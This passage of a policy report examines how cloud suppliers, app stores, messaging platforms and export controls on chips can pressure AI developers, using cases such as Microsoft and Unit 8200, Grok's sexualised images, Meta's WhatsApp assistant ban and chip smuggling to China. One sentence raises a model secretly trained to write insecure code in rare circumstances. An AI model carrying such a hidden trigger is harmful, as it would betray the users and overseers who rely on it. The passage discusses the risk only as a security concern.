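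Anthropic could not quickly replace all the computing power it buys from SpaceX. It spent about $12.1 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or $2 billion a month, to serve customers and develop new models. At full delivery it will pay SpaceX alone $3.1 billion a month. Using several suppliers limits the damage any one of them can do, and Anthropic's other supplies are also growing. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for the next three, six and twelve months.

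Anthropic also has limited power to threaten its suppliers. It must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, it plans to set up its own data centres. These would make it less dependent on the companies it rents from, but not on chipmakers.

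IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that Musk said in November that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, more than 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1. If he is right, Anthropic either thinks SpaceX is unlikely to cut it off or needs the chips too badly to refuse them.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has withdrawn cloud services because of how a customer used them. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate.

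On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's review had found evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. The company continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity.

Journalists, not Microsoft, had detected the surveillance. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith said the second review had examined only Microsoft's own business records (including accounts and internal messages) and had not opened the customer's files. He acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources knew things that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from seeing. This fits the limits that Heim and colleagues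 describe. Billing records can confirm a suspicion about heavy use, but they cannot distinguish recorded phone calls from any other large archive.

By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had probably moved its data. The *Guardian*'s sources said up to 8,000 terabytes left the Netherlands within days of the first report, and that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. A dedicated line carrying 100 gigabits a second could transfer that much in about a week. Amazon did not confirm that it had taken the work. An Israeli official told reporters the cutoff had done no operational damage.

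Microsoft enforced its terms and ended its part in the project, which its employees had protested against. There is no sign that this stopped the surveillance. Stored recordings are much easier to move than a service that needs 200,000 scarce chips, so the unit had a good substitute and could switch to it easily. The public report also gave it several weeks' warning, whereas the social network Parler had only about a day when Amazon stopped hosting it in 2021.

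### Microsoft, OpenAI and exclusivity

A contract can also stop a developer from using any other provider. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI got money and purpose-built supercomputers, and Microsoft got a fast-growing customer. After ChatGPT launched in 2022, OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing or able to supply, and exclusivity began to limit OpenAI's growth.

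The companies loosened the arrangement in stages. From January 2025 Microsoft had only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity from others if Microsoft chose not to provide it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right in a wider agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure as a company. In return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Azure remained the only cloud on which OpenAI sold API access to its models. Within a week OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

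Microsoft's control over the distribution of OpenAI's products lasted longer. In the April 2026 memo that attacked Anthropic, Dresser wrote that the Microsoft partnership had limited OpenAI's ability to reach business customers, many of whom use Amazon's Bedrock, which sells models from several developers. According to Axios, Amazon had recently announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Amazon would also be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Later that month Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud, with Azure normally getting them first.

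An exclusive provider can most easily enforce a safety condition alone, because the developer has no other supplier ready. But when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, it also invested in OpenAI and sold its models, so cutting OpenAI off would have reduced Microsoft's own profits. OpenAI now has several large suppliers, and if one refused to serve it for breaking a safety commitment, the others would have a commercial reason to take its business.

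## App stores and messaging platforms as gatekeepers

A developer with enough chips can still lose its users if an app store or messaging platform shuts out its product. Apple and Google have used this power to change how other companies behave. Meta used it to remove rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, until European regulators ordered it to let them back.

### How a distributor controls someone else's product

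Apple reviews every iPhone app and update before listing it in its store, and Google reviews Android apps similarly. If a reviewer rejects an update, the developer cannot deliver new features or security fixes until it satisfies the reviewer. Removing an app from the store stops new downloads, but installed copies usually keep working.

Apple can disable some apps that are already installed. An iPhone runs an app only if the app carries a digital signature that traces back to Apple. Companies in Apple's enterprise programme get a certificate that lets them sign apps for their own staff and distribute them without review. If Apple revokes a company's certificate, all of those apps stop opening.

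Messaging platforms control access through APIs. Businesses connect their software to WhatsApp through its Business API, and Meta sets the terms and the price per message. People who use a chatbot only inside WhatsApp lose access to it when Meta closes the chatbot's account.

App store review before listing is a weak check on AI products because the model usually runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can replace it after review without submitting an update. Stores therefore depend heavily on complaints and press reports after listing.

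Excluded developers can still offer their chatbots through a web browser. Android also lets users install apps from outside Google's store, and EU law has required Apple to allow other stores since 2024. These alternatives work best for well-known products, whose users will look for them elsewhere.

### Parler

Google suspended the social network Parler from its app store on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol. Parler was popular with supporters of Donald Trump, and some of its users had called for violence. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to submit a plan for better moderation, found the response inadequate and removed the app on 9 January. Amazon, which had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, stopped hosting the service the next night.

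If Parler had only been removed from the app stores, its website and the apps people had already installed would have kept working. Losing its cloud provider, Amazon, as well took it offline for about a month, until a smaller host accepted it. Parler sued Amazon, alleging a political motive and a conspiracy to help Twitter, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to resume hosting it. Nobody has shown that Apple, Google and Amazon coordinated, but the effect was close to that of a joint refusal.

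Apple relisted Parler in May 2021, after Parler added software to detect hate speech. The iPhone app hid posts that the software labelled as hate, but people using the website could still click through to read them. Apple therefore got the moderation it wanted only on its own devices. Google did not relist the app until September 2022.

### Facebook's enterprise certificate

In January 2019 TechCrunch reported that Facebook was paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app that could monitor nearly everything they did on their phones. Apple had made Facebook withdraw a similar app from the App Store the year before. Facebook avoided App Store review by distributing the new app under its enterprise certificate, which Apple allowed only for employees' apps.

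Apple revoked the certificate within a day of the report. Facebook's staff could no longer open test versions of Facebook and Instagram, or the internal apps they used for shuttle buses and lunch menus. Facebook ended the iPhone programme, and Apple restored the certificate the next day. Apple also briefly revoked Google's certificate that week over a similar app.

The penalty worked because it took away something Facebook valued more than the research app. It also did Apple little harm, because revoking the certificate inconvenienced only Facebook's employees, whereas removing the main Facebook app would have angered millions of iPhone owners. But Apple, like Microsoft with Unit 8200, acted only after journalists had found the breach.

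### Grok and the sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photographs of real people to show them undressed or in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

On 9 January 2026 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk's companies fixed the problem. They argued that the images broke both stores' rules, and pointed out that under pressure from the Trump administration the stores had quickly removed apps for reporting sightings of immigration officers. A coalition of 28 advocacy groups soon made the same demand.

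X first restricted image generation on its platform to paying customers. On 14 January it announced that nobody would be able to use Grok on X to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These changes cannot be attributed to the app stores alone, because Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

Apple's role became public in April, when NBC News reported on a letter from the company to the senators. In January, Apple had told the developers of X and Grok that they were breaking its rules and needed to improve moderation. It judged that the next version of X had largely solved the problem, but it rejected the next version of Grok and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version of Grok after further changes. These changes are the best evidence that Apple's threat worked, because they followed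 a specific rejection. In April, however, NBC News still found sexualised images of real people made with Grok.

The stores did not clearly hold other apps to the same rules. In January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of apps in each store that could digitally undress people. Because Apple had warned Grok's developer privately, other developers could not learn from the case how much moderation was enough.

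### When the store has a favourite assistant

In August 2025 X and Grok's developer, xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas, claiming that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone illegally shut out other chatbots. They said the deal gave OpenAI exclusive access to a huge number of users' requests, and that Apple favoured ChatGPT in the App Store's rankings and recommendations. Apple and OpenAI denied the claims, and Apple said the deal was not exclusive. That autumn the judge refused to dismiss the case, but did not rule on its merits.

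The ranking claim is weaker, because DeepSeek's chatbot topped the App Store's free chart in January 2025, after Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone. The integration claim is more serious, because a rival that users must download and open is at a disadvantage against an assistant built into the phone. Apple weakened the exclusivity claim in January 2026 by choosing Google's Gemini models for the next version of Siri, but this did not help Grok.

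The European Commission has dealt with the same disadvantage on Android. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival assistants equal access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses, as Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* describes. Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027. The order rests on the Digital Markets Act, which does not require the Commission to prove an abuse first.

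### Meta's ban on WhatsApp assistants

Meta opened the WhatsApp Business API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The Spanish assistant Luzia joined WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025 (Schrepel, 2026, *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*). From November 2024, their developers paid nothing for replies to users' questions.

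On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar general-purpose AI assistants. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on the platform. It covered companies whose main service was AI (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta's AI rivals must have WhatsApp access*, 2026), so an airline could still use a chatbot to answer its passengers. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained in WhatsApp.

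Meta's stated reason was that chatbots put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to a WhatsApp spokesperson quoted by Pinsent Masons. Meta also said that rivals did not need WhatsApp because people could find AI in app stores, on websites and on their devices, according to Total Telecom's *Let third party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta*.

Meta's second argument was stronger for some rivals than for others. WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* reports that OpenAI directed its 50 million WhatsApp users to its own app and that Microsoft withdrew Copilot from WhatsApp. Both companies had well-known apps. Luzia stood to lose far more because it had built its business on people who preferred to chat in WhatsApp.

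### The fee and the European Commission's order

The Commission opened an investigation in December and warned Meta in February that it might impose interim measures while the investigation continued. On 4 March Meta let rival assistants back in for a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the user's country.

If a user asks ten questions a day and each answer is one message, the developer would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 a month for that user, on top of computing costs. Leading chatbots charge subscribers roughly €20 a month, and most people use free versions. The Commission told Meta in April that the fee was equivalent to the ban. Meta then offered a month of free access from 13 May while the two sides discussed a settlement.

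On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before October 2025, including free access, within five working days. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). On Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, the daily penalty could reach about $27.5 million. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

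It was the second such order under the EU competition rules in force since 2004, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Under the earlier rules, the Commission also imposed interim measures in 2001 on IMS Health, a seller of pharmaceutical sales data (Houthoff, *A rare show of force*, 2026).

The Commission published the full decision in October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission held that access to WhatsApp "does not need to be indispensable", because Meta had built the API for outside companies and already let them in. It could therefore find a likely abuse even though ChatGPT had other ways to reach users.

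The March fee undermines Meta's argument about technical strain. If Meta could carry the traffic when rivals paid for it, limited capacity might justify a price that covers the cost, but not a ban. Meta's complaint about having to offer access for free is stronger. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports Meta's objection that OpenAI and other giants would get a paid product for nothing, "subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Other businesses also get free replies to customers' questions, but many of them buy marketing messages too, while an assistant sends mostly free replies and can send a great many. Schrepel found no earlier Commission order in an abuse-of-dominance case that set the price at zero, and the decision does not specify what fee would be lawful.

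The Commission's finding of irreparable harm depends on its argument that small assistants could lose their chance to challenge the largest companies while it was still investigating. EU antitrust investigations take almost four years on average, according to a study cited in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. At that pace, this one would end in late 2029, several months after the order expires.

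The interim measures could not fully reverse the effects of Meta's policy. Meta had already moved OpenAI and Microsoft, two of its strongest rivals, off WhatsApp, and by June neither had confirmed that it would return. The start-up behind the assistant Poke welcomed the order, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). Smaller companies like this have the most to gain from it. Ribera said that half of the complainants were American.

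### Italy, Brazil and the appeal

Italy acted first. In July 2025 its competition authority began investigating how Meta had placed its assistant in WhatsApp, and in November it added the new terms to the case, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy. The Commission therefore left Italy out of its February warning, but extended its case to Italy in April, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

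Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend the ban in January 2026 after complaints from chatbot companies, including Luzia. Meta then exempted Brazilian phone numbers from the ban. When CADE's tribunal upheld the order in March, Meta offered rivals access in Brazil at a price it set, as it had just done in Europe.

Meta appealed the Commission's order in August (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). The General Court, which hears the case first, had not ruled by early December. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission order, but a company can ask the court to suspend it, and the court did suspend the IMS Health order. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, written before the full decision came out, treated whether WhatsApp is indispensable as the decisive question. The appeal may well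 test whether the Commission had to show that it is.

### Clear rules, appeals and rival products

| Case | How clear the rule was | Who could overturn the decision | Gatekeeper's competing product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | Vague: moderate violent posts adequately | The stores themselves; a court refused to help against Amazon | No close equivalent |
| Facebook's certificate | Clear: employees' apps only | Apple | Messaging apps, but not the research app |
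| Grok | Clear ban on the images, unclear how much moderation was enough | Apple, short of a lawsuit | Siri, with ChatGPT built in |
| WhatsApp assistants | Clear: no general-purpose assistants | Competition authorities and courts | Meta AI |

Companies complied quickly when the rules were clear. Facebook knew what it had to stop and got its certificate back within two days, while Parler needed four months to work out what Apple would accept. The WhatsApp ban was just as clear but had no safety purpose. It excluded AI assistants however safely they behaved, so no rival could comply by improving its product. It also exempted Meta's own assistant, whereas Apple's ban on sexualised images formally applied to every app in the store.

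The excluded companies had very different levels of protection. An app developer can appeal to Apple's own review board. In the EU, it is also entitled to a statement of reasons and can take the dispute to an outside body. Competition authorities helped the assistants excluded from WhatsApp because Meta offered a rival product. They would have had much less reason to help Parler, which mainly complained that the stores had judged its moderation unfairly.

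Apple also treated a small company more harshly than a powerful one. It gave Parler 24 hours to answer before removing it, but sent X and Grok private warnings and gave them several chances to submit new versions. X has hundreds of millions of users, and its owner, Elon Musk, was already suing Apple for favouring a competitor, so removing either app would have angered customers and given Musk new evidence for his case.

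## Export controls on chips, cloud services and data

A government can forbid a sale that both sides want, whereas app stores and cloud companies can withhold only what they sell themselves. The United States has forbidden sales of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, mainly to China, with the stated aim of keeping them from the Chinese military. China in turn controls exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets.

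### Why chips are the narrowest point

Nvidia relies on TSMC because no other manufacturer produces the most advanced chips in anywhere near the quantity it needs. TSMC uses ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the finest circuits. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades turning this idea into a product, and a newcomer would still need years even with unlimited money.

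Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines, which print coarser lines. To print fine ones, SMIC has to expose the same layer several times, and each extra pass adds cost and defects. SMIC still makes AI chips for Huawei this way. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, but in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year.

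### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. TSMC's factories rely on American machines, so the finished chip counts as a direct product of American technology. TSMC complies because it would otherwise risk losing those machines and their spare parts.

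In October 2023 the Commerce Department used the rule against two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries, which manufacture chips designed by other companies, then needed a licence to supply either company or its subsidiaries, a total of 13 entities.

The rule works only if the foundry knows who the customer is. In 2024 a teardown found a part made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department told foundries to presume that advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless an approved company vouched for them. In November 2026 it narrowed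 the ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Four years of changing rules

| Date | American rule or decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above set levels of computing speed and link speed | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Drops the link-speed test, adds one for performance per unit of area, and covers Chinese-owned firms everywhere | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
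| January 2025 | Licensing worldwide, with caps for most countries | Commerce said in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April to August 2025 | Blocks the H20, then allows it for 15 percent of the revenue | Beijing told companies to avoid it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December |
| November 2026 | Covers remote use and five more countries, and repeals most of the January 2025 rule | Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get licences |

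A fixed threshold encourages chipmakers to design products that fall just below it, as Nvidia did in 2022 and 2023. The H800 kept the computing speed of Nvidia's best chip and lost only part of the speed of its links to other chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest. It let close American allies buy freely, shut out China and other embargoed countries, and capped computing power for more than 120 others. It also controlled the export of the trained parameters of the strongest closed models. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) calls the caps an unworkable rationing system, and both industry and allied governments had protested. The repeal in November 2026 also removed the control on model parameters, but the government had already applied export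 law to Anthropic's models through a separate order in June.

Under the rules in force in December 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China and many other countries, now including Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to those five countries do not need a licence if the chips are for an American-headquartered company's own data centres, but the exporter has to report them. The exemption favours Amazon or Microsoft over a local cloud company in Brazil that wants the same chips. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

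### Renting chips that one may not buy

For most of this period, a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could rent one in Malaysia. This was legal because the US Commerce Department had concluded in a 2009 legal opinion that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export. It repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

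Commerce narrowed the gap in November 2026 without declaring cloud services to be exports. It regulated the chips instead. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Commerce measures the amount in "total processing performance":

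performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s, in one data centre or several that work as a unit. By the same arithmetic as before, 760 H200s would need about 12 years to finish the training run of 10^26 operations described earlier. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller clusters in many unconnected data centres, which might be adequate for serving users but would be poorly suited to training one large model.

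Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule. Commerce cannot easily take back chips already in Malaysia, so it relies on the owner's need for the next generation of chips.

Another remaining gap is that American controls do not stop anyone from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, which can then pass them on (McGuire 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, could therefore buy chips without a licence.

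### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. If the middle figure is right, the number smuggled was not far below Huawei's output for 2025, and the smuggled chips were better than Huawei's. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of American servers to China.

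Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to McGuire, Nvidia certified it in November 2023, three weeks after Commerce blocked sales to Chinese-owned firms everywhere and four days after a new Singaporean company became its owner. Megaspeed had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list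 in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he gave no number. Estimates of how well the controls have worked depend on that number.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to a prohibited country. Commerce could choose among inspections, declarations by the owner, and signals from the chip itself. The signal method relies on the speed of light:

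distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × response time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 750 km from the server, and mainland China is more than 2,000 km away. A slower response does not show that the chip is farther away, because networks also cause delays. The method also cannot show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could still rent it remotely.

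In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but at the end of November it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so a smuggler could move the chips back before the inspectors came.

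Congressional leaders have attached the act and two others to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes all three. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and would also cover remote use. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and require American permission to service restricted machines in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to match the American rules. McGuire expects all three acts to pass by the end of the year.

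### Data that may not leave the country

States also restrict data. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has limited deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries, or companies they control, bulk sensitive data about Americans. The threshold is 100 people for genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and 10,000 for health or financial records. Selling these buyers data above the threshold is illegal. Hiring a Chinese supplier with access to such data is, for most kinds of data, legal only under strict security requirements.

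In one of the Justice Department's examples, an American company trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data and licenses the chatbot worldwide, and it can reproduce the data in its answers. The department treats that licence as illegal if the company knew, or should have known, that Chinese customers could extract the data.

China's rules are broader. A company needs a government security assessment before it exports personal data on more than a million people, or any "important data", a category that the authorities define. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies from handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval.

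Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send video from its Chinese cars abroad, and that the American government would not let it train on the video in China. Tesla used publicly available videos of Chinese streets instead. Developers of general language models are much less affected, because neither country's rules restrict public web pages. The rules give states leverage over products that need records of particular people or places, such as products for medicine, genetics and driving.

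### Rare earths and the refusal to buy

China has used its control over rare earths to get American chip controls loosened. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Ford halted a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it had run short of magnets. In July the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that this was part of a trade deal over magnets.

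In October 2025 China adopted its own version of the foreign direct product rule. It claimed the right to license goods made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value, with case-by-case review for advanced chipmaking. As with gallium, the threat was that China would cut off supply rather than raise the price. Three weeks later China and the United States agreed to a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

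Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that Washington allowed. In July 2025, two weeks after the United States reversed its H20 ban, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden means of tracking or disabling it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and Nvidia denied that the chip contained either. Within weeks officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, and in September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told the largest companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Location checks therefore have a drawback for the United States, since they give China a plausible security reason to buy from Huawei.

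Even for a country short of computing power, refusing a permitted chip makes sense if Beijing expects Washington to change its policy again, as it had done twice in four months. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter.

### Bought time or faster substitution?

Supporters argue that the controls have kept China short of computing power while American developers pulled ahead. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023,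 with a range of 4 to 14.

Those seven months are weak evidence that the controls work. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them, and Chinese developers have also narrowed it through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Supporters can reply that the government should close these routes, as Commerce did with remote access in November. The chip shortage also limits how widely a model can be used, because a company with few chips can train one excellent model and still be unable to serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

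Critics respond that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, reported that its revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier. In his Senate statement, Huang argued that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Nvidia would profit from that policy, but the argument also follows from how leverage works, since a threat to cut off supply has little force against a customer who has already switched suppliers.

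China was already trying to replace foreign chips, however. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to meet 70 percent of the country's chip demand with domestic production by 2025. The controls probably made this effort more urgent and brought it more revenue. Its success depends on manufacturing. Chinese companies can design a competitive AI chip within a few years, but producing millions of them requires machines that ASML took decades to develop. Controls on the machines are therefore likely to remain effective for longer than controls on the chips, and they do not block sales of finished chips, which might keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

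The United States has not followed either strategy well. It blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to switch suppliers, and then restored their access in July. Following either strategy consistently would probably have achieved more.

### American companies on Chinese models

Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, and American companies have adopted them. In a joint investigation published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that companies adopt these models because they cost little, are easy to customise and perform nearly as well as the best models. The committees also found that the United States lacks an open-weight competitor at the same price and quality.

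Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, including one for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models would also take years and cost billions. The comparison is weak on leverage, because a carrier depends on Huawei for parts and updates, while Airbnb has its own copy of Qwen that Alibaba cannot revoke. Alibaba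 could withhold the next version, but Airbnb could then switch to another model without replacing any hardware.

The committees are more convincing when they warn that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. A company that downloads a model cannot inspect the data it was trained on, and the developer could have trained it to write insecure code in rare circumstances. This risk matters more for sensitive work, so it is a good reason to keep such models out of power-grid software but a much weaker reason to stop companies using them to summarise complaints about holiday flats.

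The chip controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to release their models openly. A developer that lacks the chips to serve the world can still win users abroad by letting them run its model on their own chips. The committees add that open release is a Chinese strategy with state backing. Either way, anyone whom an American developer cuts off can use these models instead, which reduces the leverage of every developer that sells a closed model. In September 2026 a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

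### What licences have asked for

Governments attach conditions to chip licences, and the published ones concern security, loyalty and commerce. The January 2025 US rule came closest to setting a safety condition. It offered access to buyers who accepted certain "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In practice, these meant guarding data centres, vetting staff and protecting model parameters from theft. In November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, it announced security and reporting requirements.

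The January 2026 rule for sales to China, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to half of what the seller ships to American customers. The seller must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the United States, but only to confirm their performance.

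No published licence condition requires a buyer to test an AI model for dangerous abilities or to keep a promise about safeguards, though one could exist in an individual licence, since those are confidential. The US Commerce Department already makes chip buyers accept audits and screen their users, and it could add a duty to test models to those conditions. But the duty would bind only foreign buyers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need no licence to buy or rent chips in the United States.

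## Government orders against a single developer

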